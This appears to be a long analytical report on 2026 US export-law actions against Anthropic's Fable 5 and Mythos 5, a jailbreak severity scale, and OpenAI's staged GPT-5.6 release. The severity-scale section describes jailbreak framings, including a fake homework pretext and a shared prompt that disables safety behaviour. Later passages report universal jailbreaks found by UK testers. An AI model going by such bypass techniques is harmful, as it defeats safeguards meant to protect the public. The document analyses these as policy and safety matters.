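Lutnick had described Anthropic's promises more broadly four days earlier. In the June 26 letter, he wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without elaborating. "Releases" could mean anything from advance notice to a say in the launch date. In its published list, Anthropic offers officials time to test a model but does not give them a veto or promise to wait for their approval.

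The commitments may matter more than the classifier. Anthropic can retrain the classifier in weeks and relax it later, whereas early access lets officials object to every major model before its release. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that would apply such rules equally to all frontier developers, which would be better for the company than promises that bind only Anthropic.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

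In June, Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious Amazon's finding was, with no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

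| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One or two prompts are enough |
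| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If a jailbreak scores zero on this criterion, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the total across all criteria sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

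Suppose someone discovers that Fable 5 will list the flaws in any program if the user calls it homework for an invented course. The trick works on the first try and has spread widely on social media. If it reveals only flaws that free scanning tools already find, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though it is easy and public. Now suppose the same trick makes Fable 5 find serious flaws that no other tool can find, in many kinds of software, and write working attacks for expert hackers. It would get the top score on all four criteria and reach CJS-4.

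In a third version, which falls between these, a researcher finds the trick after months of work, reports it privately, and can use it to reveal only one flaw. Breadth and discoverability would both score zero, which lowers the total. But reviewers could still raise the level if the flaw was critical, previously unknown, and in software that millions of people use.

The baseline moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same answer today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic gave a CJS-4 rating to another example, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

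If Anthropic's comparative tests are right, Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0, which makes the scale convenient for its main author. The scale also leaves the June disagreement partly unsettled, because assessors score what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while officials were worried about what else it might allow.

The Resilient Cyber article raises two further problems. The first is that the CJS criteria don't account for how a model is deployed, though a jailbreak matters much less in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations often misused CVSS scores by treating them as a complete measure of risk, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on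 them. The second problem is that companies would be grading failures of their own products. The writer would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, but he is a founding member of OWASP's competing project.

### Whether the change made Fable 5 safer

The government's case starts from what the model can do if its filter fails. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the researchers apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Officials could worry that the filter had failed without showing that this information was new. The new classifier closed that gap. It blocks a kind of behaviour rather than a particular wording, so it probably stops some related tricks as well. Anthropic's own categories give the government's case some support. The company called the behaviour in Amazon's report routine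 defensive work, but it lists developing exploits as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should refuse.

Katie Moussouris had argued that no developer could remove this behaviour without making the model worse at defence. The extra blocks on coding and debugging support her argument, at least in the short term. They took some use of the best public model away from defenders but hindered attackers very little, because several models on the market could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, as Anthropic's tests showed.

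One of those models was Opus 4.8, the fallback for blocked requests, so a user who tries Amazon's technique could get much the same result from the older model unless its own safeguards prevent it. Any real gain in safety comes from the classifier keeping that user from going further with Fable 5. The size of that gain depends on whether the technique could ever have led to something worse, and neither side has published evidence on that. Based on what is known, the change probably made Fable 5 a little harder to misuse, but the drawbacks for ordinary users were easier to see than the benefit.

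### What happened to the safeguards and the scale

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards later in the summer, although the June dispute had been about hacking. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 7, reports a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms would now usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself. Anthropic had also promised to refine the new cyber classifier over the weeks after the relaunch, but it is not clear how far it has done so.

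The restrictions on a later model give some idea of which security work Anthropic wants to allow. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to scan source code for vulnerabilities, while requests to write exploits or attack a network go to another model. That would allow much of the work that defenders complained of losing in June.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and several of its main competitors, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and how easily attackers can use them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria overlap heavily with those in Anthropic's severity scale, so the Forum may well have built on the July draft.

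## Whether US export law covers access to an AI model

Lutnick's withdrawal of the June 12 controls restored access to the models but left open whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls. Commerce controls exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS writes and enforces the detailed rules under the Act, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover goods, software and "technology", which in export law means know-how, such as the blueprint for a jet engine.

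The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. To defend the order, the government would have to show that export law covers the models and that letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it. It would then need only one of the two provisions to support the order.

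### How is-informed letters normally work

Most export controls start from the Commerce Control List, a public list that gives each controlled item a classification number. Exporters look up their products on it. But an American product that isn't on the list can still need a licence if it is going to a dangerous user or will be put to a dangerous use (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

An exporter often can't know that a customer supplies a weapons plant. Suppose a US firm sells ordinary pumps to a trading company in Dubai, and intelligence agencies know that the company supplies such a plant. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write to the firm privately, and from then on the firm needs a licence for each sale to that customer. BIS usually uses "is-informed" letters for this purpose. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic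 "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China. Broader public restrictions often follow.

The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign customer at once. Just Security described it as a familiar tool used with unprecedented breadth.

### Weights, outputs and access

"Exporting a model" can mean at least three things. The table uses the distinctions that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, drew three days after the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

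| Object of control | What the foreign person gets | Whom a control would affect | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model file itself | Anthropic's foreign staff who work with the file, and anyone the company sends a copy | Good |
| Outputs | Particular answers, such as working attack code | Users who ask for those answers | Arguable for some answers |
| Access | The ability to send requests to the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Poor |

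Someone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. Access to the model lets someone get more than the single answer in an output, but only until Anthropic cuts them off.

A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the people the company needed to fix the problem. Ordinary customers would have been unaffected, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the server. A control on dangerous outputs would have required better filters. Only a control on access required Anthropic to cut off foreign users altogether, and the government's legal case is weakest for that kind of control.

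### A model as "technology"

ECRA defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of goods, software or other technology. Weights fit this definition reasonably well, since they are information and nobody can run the model without them. Commerce had also treated weights as controllable before, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put those of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so Fable 5's weights were not on the list when Lutnick wrote. The government's case doesn't depend on a listing, because section 744.22 applies to any item the regulations cover, listed or not.

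The difficulty is the word "necessary", because the letter did not identify anything that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. Both models can help someone write attack code, but people wrote attack code long before either existed. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that wording goes back at least to 1996 and was not written with language models in mind.

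If the government called the models software instead, it would probably have no authority over foreign users inside the United States. Export law distinguishes source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, as Harvard Law Review explains, and weights look more like object code because no human can read them.

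The government would probably succeed in arguing that US export law covers a model's weights. It could then stop Anthropic from sending them to a foreign company, but that alone would not let it stop a foreigner from typing a question to the model.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter covered two kinds of export: sending or taking the models out of the country, and releasing them to a foreign national inside it. Sending the weights to a cloud company's data centre abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, the reply leaves the country but the model doesn't. When a French engineer in Chicago sends a prompt to the same server, nothing crosses the border, so the government has to argue that Anthropic "released" the model to the engineer.

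BIS's past statements count against treating use of a model as a release of its technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown summarises them, using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies across the industry had built their compliance around them. The government could fairly reply that no one in 2014 was asking about a model that can write exploits, and that an agency may change its position. But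 BIS would then have made that change in a private letter backed by criminal penalties, while still publishing the opposite advice for every other cloud company on its website.

#### The distillation argument

The strongest argument for treating access as a release is based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the original's ability, even though nobody has obtained the original's weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that access transfers nothing.

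Harvard Law Review cites the object-code exclusion in response. The regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. It would therefore be odd to treat a chat as a release because someone might, with far more effort, rebuild part of the model from millions of chats.

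This analogy is weak in one respect, because Anthropic itself says distillation already happens. But distillation is a reason to control bulk querying, perhaps only by users linked to foreign AI developers, and the letter applied equally to a nurse in Toronto asking one question.

#### The outputs theory

Rozenshtein also suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology. If technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items, then an answer explaining how to build such a tool could qualify. This would avoid the argument about release, because Anthropic plainly releases the model's answers when it sends them to users.

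This seems right for some answers, since a complete plan for a controlled weapon is still dangerous when a model writes it. But the letter named the two models and required a licence for them, without mentioning their outputs or which controlled items those outputs might help to build. Most of what the models produce is ordinary code, correspondence and homework help, which isn't needed to build a weapon.

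Rozenshtein says that to justify banning all access because some outputs are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that the ban was a precaution, needed because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how good the filters were. That would be awkward for the government if Anthropic is right that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards. Another objection is that an answer nobody has asked for yet is only potential access, which BIS says is not a release.

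#### The exception for published software

Because Fable 5 had been on sale to the general public, Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations.

This argument is weak on its own, because Anthropic gave the public access to the model but kept the model itself private. The exception fits an open-weight model much better. The argument still creates a problem for the government. If every answer releases Fable 5 to the person who receives it, then for three days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had been releasing the model to anyone who signed up, which starts to look like publication. If answers don't release it, the exception is irrelevant, but so is most of the order. The government could reply that this wasn't publication, because Anthropic's terms of service limit what users may do. The argument would not have helped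 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the general public.

#### What Congress and BIS did about remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote use of controlled items. The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that BIS didn't already have this power, since the bill would otherwise be unnecessary.

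Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar made a similar argument about chips when they introduced a separate bill on June 26, the day Commerce let the first partners use Mythos 5 again. They argued that existing controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but do not adequately deal with people who rent them through the cloud, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

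Courts are wary of reading much into bills that have not passed, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would cover remote access to items subject to the regulations, so the government would still have to show that a model is such an item.

A later rule is probably better evidence. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. According to BIS (2026), its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for the chips themselves when they are for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.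 It does not declare that renting computing power is an export. The control applies to a physical object and depends on how its owner would use it, which is a familiar approach in export law.

The government's public rule on remote access was an obvious place to use the Anthropic letter's theory that such access is already an export, but the government didn't use it. If it believed the theory, it could have said so in one sentence instead of taking the longer route. That choice isn't an admission that the theory is wrong, however, and the rule deals with chips, not models.

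### Interim controls by letter

The text of section 4817(b)(1) gives the government's case some support. It requires the Commerce Secretary to set controls on emerging technologies, "including through interim controls (such as by informing a person...)" that an export needs a licence. Congress therefore plainly expected Commerce to use letters to impose interim controls.

But the same sentence limits those controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", as the official text on govinfo shows. Subsection (a) sets up a process in which several agencies together identify the technologies that matter, with a period for public notice and comment. They have to consider three things:

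- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what controls would do to its development in the United States
- whether controls would actually slow its spread abroad

The section's history suggests that this process was its main purpose. Congress had considered letting the committee that reviews foreign investment also review US companies' investments abroad, to protect new technologies. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that the idea failed because it would have covered many harmless investments but not sales of the same technology. Congress instead strengthened the export control system's process for identifying sensitive technologies. A letter that skips the identification step uses the power without the process Congress added.

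Commerce could answer that it identified AI as an emerging technology years ago, and that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for a full public process. The second argument is persuasive, because the word "interim" must mean something. The first is weaker, because Cremean found that Commerce had been slow to turn its general interest in AI into specific controls, and that its few controls on AI software were narrow. She argues that broad controls on AI software would mostly fail the three statutory tests. Fable 5 is a fair example, since a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report.

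#### Kessler's testimony

At the July hearing, Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee why the order had needed no review by other agencies. According to S&P Global, he said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process BIS uses for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This is a poor answer for section 4817, under which an interagency process first decides which technologies the letters can cover, though it may well describe how BIS handles ordinary letters about a suspicious buyer.

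Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the order had resulted from Andy Jassy's warning. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not produce the evaluation or give the date CAISI carried it out, and a court would want both.

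Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should review the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order. That remark could hurt the government in a later case, because it suggests that BIS sees the letters partly as a way to get companies to join a programme that Congress never made compulsory.

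### A worldwide rule based on a few countries

Section 744.22(b) has fewer procedural conditions than section 4817, so it was probably the safer provision for Commerce to use. It covers any item subject to the regulations and doesn't require anyone to identify the technology first. BIS needs to find only an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in a listed country such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

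The argument for applying the licence rule worldwide is that spies can hide who and where they are. An intelligence officer in Beijing could use a front company in Singapore, a borrowed account in Germany or software that disguises their location, and Anthropic had no way to tell. A rule limited to the listed countries would stop only those who didn't take such steps. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

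But the regulation refers to requiring a licence for specific exports, and it is hard to call every use by every foreigner specific. If the chance of diversion through an unlisted country were enough to require a licence, BIS could extend any rule about Chinese or Russian military intelligence to the whole world, and the list of countries would have no purpose. The letter also did not state what military intelligence would do with the models. The users it cut off included the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

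Commerce weakened its own position two weeks later by exempting the listed partners' foreign staff. If having a vetted employer was enough to control the risk from those staff, the first letter had covered many people unnecessarily.

The government has not published a test for "unacceptable risk" either. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. The government could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which would keep controls rare. Or it could act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even a common one, on the grounds that no one can take an ability back once it has spread. The first test requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model in the world, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second, which is easier to apply.

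Of the four steps in the government's argument, the first is sound for weights, the second is weak, and the last two both have serious gaps. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before the press published the letter and had to guess at its contents. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, judged the legal backing novel and uncertain. The better reading is that Commerce could have controlled copies of the weights, and perhaps certain outputs, but exceeded its powers when it required a licence for ordinary use.

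### Emergency economic powers

The government might have done better to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which it would not have to prove that a chat "releases" anything. IEEPA lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and it is the basis for most US sanctions, which the Treasury runs. Its wording covers many kinds of transaction besides exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

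The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", a limit that export control law lacks. Congress had things like books and films in mind, but a model's written answers arguably qualify too. In its *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a case about sanctions connected to the International Criminal Court, the U.S. government cited the amendment as one reason the plaintiffs had nothing to fear for their speech.

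Harvard Law Review finds other problems. The most obvious existing emergency order, on information technology, deals with imports and requires officials to decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, a test that a rule against Canadians and Britons would fail. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it could not have acted in quite the same way. Commerce can't simply adopt the Treasury's broader reading, because its powers come from a different statute.

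### Free speech

In US law, a requirement to get a licence before communicating is a prior restraint, and courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such licensing schemes to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter had no deadline, no standard for granting a licence and no process for court review.

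Whether the First Amendment limits export controls on an AI model depends on what the government is controlling. The closest precedents come from challenges to US restrictions on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that people don't read. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.

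Outputs have a stronger claim to protection as speech. They are mostly words, and the people who read them have an interest in receiving them even if the machine has no rights of its own. The outputs theory is therefore risky for the government. It solves the problem of release by treating the model's answers as what Commerce controls, which invites the objection that Commerce is licensing speech according to its content. The government would reply that working attack code is a tool, and that it is regulating what the code does rather than what it expresses. That reply is persuasive for an exploit but much less so for an explanation of how a bug works. A ban on all access covers both, as well as the model's answers on every other subject.

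### The limits on judicial review

An order can exceed the government's powers and still survive, because Congress made export controls unusually hard to challenge. People who object to a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts strike down arbitrary or unlawful actions. ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the APA. Challengers can still claim that a decision is unconstitutional or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. To win an *ultra vires* claim, they have to show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit, not just that it read an ambiguous rule unconvincingly.

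Two cases show how high that bar is. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (D.D.C. 2020), FedEx argued that the export rules violated due process and went beyond ECRA because they forced it either to drop certain foreign customers or to risk penalties over parcels it was carrying. The trial court dismissed the suit, and an appeals court agreed. In July 2022 the same appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, rejected foreign companies' argument that Commerce broke clear legal limits under ECRA by restricting exports to them over human rights abuses. Cremean concludes that courts will generally uphold export decisions. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a divided appeals panel also deferred to the government on security and ruled against the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

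This changes which arguments against the order matter most. The advisory opinions and the 2016 rule show that BIS departed from its earlier views, but a court could call that a change of interpretation. The words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" are more promising, because Congress wrote them and they read like a real condition. The list of countries in section 744.22 is similar, though BIS wrote that limit itself. First Amendment claims are not subject to the *ultra vires* test.

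### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, in a suit filed on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The order would have applied to its Canadian developers even if Anthropic had been able to maintain access for Americans. That made Legion a better plaintiff than a customer with only American staff, because the government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off such a customer.

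Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It asked the judge to set the order aside and wanted its access back while the case continued, as Mealey's' *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports.

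The APA claim looked weaker because of ECRA's exemption from the APA, as did the IEEPA claim because the letter did not rely on IEEPA. The claim that Commerce exceeded its authority under ECRA was the most direct test of whether access is an export.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before any reported ruling. That gave Legion what it had asked for and probably left the court with little to decide, since judges usually dismiss a case once there is no order to set aside. Legion could argue that the government stopped voluntarily and might do it again, which sometimes prevents dismissal, and Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal would support that argument. The June filings are the last publicly reported step in the case. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of Legion's suit or any other challenge to the order.

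## The staged release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs half as much as Sol; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On June 26, the day Commerce let the first partners use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released all three to about 20 organisations that the government had approved. No order required OpenAI to limit the launch, and it is the first US developer known to have done so because the government asked. OpenAI released the models to the public 13 days later.

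### The request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or the release to start with only about 20 customers.

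The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. The Information reported that Altman told staff about it on June 24. He spoke to Lutnick the same day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off, even though the company had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited launch.

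Axios called this the first time the government had asked a US AI company to restrict a model before launch. But according to an earlier account, officials had tried to talk Anthropic out of launching Fable 5. If so, the GPT-5.6 request was only the first such request to succeed.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Test results support the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI still placed Sol below "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

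It is less clear why the request covered the smaller models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) described Terra as roughly a match for GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. But OpenAI also reported that all three models improved strongly on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason, so that may have been the concern.

### How customers got access

The preview was by invitation only. OpenAI told customers in a help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, that there was no application or waitlist and that ChatGPT would not include the models. Invited organisations used the models through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and needed separate approval for each. The models were also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026).

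OpenAI described the government's role in choosing customers in several ways. In a memo to staff on June 25, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement the next day, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report a third version, in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

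"Feedback" could mean a veto or just a comment. Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how OpenAI understood the word, since he was explaining to his own staff why they could not launch as they had hoped. Nobody outside the process knows whether officials rejected any customers or what they looked for in one. OpenAI had not named any of the 20 or so organisations when the preview began, according to an Associated Press report in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

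OpenAI said it expected to add more companies the following week. It's unclear how many it added before July 7, when it announced that it was widening the preview worldwide and would launch publicly two days later.

### What changed before the public launch

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

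Altman told CNBC (2026) on launch day that when officials found something in their tests of the models, OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good to have. He said the company had made "many changes" along the way but gave no examples.

OpenAI published one system card for the preview and another for the public launch, and comparing them gives some idea of what he meant. The July card adds to its main points that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI warned that this would hinder some innocent users, and it let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model. It also said it was taking further steps to keep out high-risk organisations and places, and it required individual users of its most capable cyber models to turn on stronger account security.

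The tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the system that monitors conversations caught 81.6% of a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, and the July card reports 80.6%. This test therefore doesn't show that the safeguards got much stricter in those two weeks.

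There is no sign that OpenAI retrained the models. Their scores on health questions and on refusing dangerous biology requests are the same in both cards, although OpenAI may have reprinted the June results. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models' weights or other parts of their design, and that the company did not respond to its questions.

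According to the July card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected that more testing would find similar ones. Its testers had help that real attackers wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live readings from the classifiers.

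Even so, the government's response is hard to reconcile with its June 12 order. Officials had taken Fable 5 off the market over a bypass that looked narrow, but less than four weeks later they raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, whose testers kept finding broad bypasses. Perhaps officials had learned that no safeguard is perfect. They may also have trusted OpenAI more to deal with problems as they came up. Because the government published neither its findings nor its criteria, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether officials had seen the British results.

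### Whether the delay gave defenders a head start

The security argument for a short delay is that defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers look for them, which is also the argument behind Project Glasswing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made a general version of it in September, when he said that the US and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. OpenAI makes much the same case for its defender programme, Daybreak, in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

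The argument works only if defenders have the model during the delay, and most did not have GPT-5.6. OpenAI already ran a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives identity-verified security professionals more freedom to use its models for hacking-related work, but membership did not include access to the preview. Four days before the preview began, OpenAI launched a programme for security companies to use its models in protecting their customers, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that it used the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of Sol for vetted defenders, until August, a month after the public launch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates in the meantime.

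Some of the 20 organisations may well have used the preview to find and fix flaws in important software, but there is no public count of such repairs. The better evidence for a head start is that the Anthropic partners that got Mythos 5 back on June 26 had it for nearly two weeks before the public could use Sol. It is not known whether officials planned it that way.

The stated purpose in June was to give the two White House offices time to test the model's security before a wider release. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* described officials as looking for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. The government seems to have used the two weeks for this testing, so the delay is easier to defend as time for testing than as time for patching.

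### Delay before launch compared with withdrawal after it

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A licence requirement backed by criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Who went without | Everyone who had been using the models | People waiting for the launch, and some early testers |
| How long | 18 full days for Fable 5, and 13 for the first Mythos 5 partners | 13 days from preview to public launch |
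| What they could use meanwhile | Opus 4.8 and other older Claude models | GPT-5.5 |
| Known changes | A new safety classifier and promises to the government | Stricter safeguards and tighter access, with most details unpublished |
| Court challenge | A suit by a customer, Legion LegalTech | None known |

The government's request may have delayed the general launch by less than thirteen days. Roytburg and Nolan report that human testers were due to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before that launch. OpenAI might have wanted some of that time even without the request, and it never announced what its launch date would otherwise have been.

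The harm per day was also much smaller than in Anthropic's case. When Fable 5 went offline, products built on it stopped working and subscribers lost something they had paid for. Companies that had never had GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5. Early testers, however, could lose access, because testing the model did not guarantee a place in the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes a complaint from one tester, Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, that after losing access he "quickly started to go insane without it".

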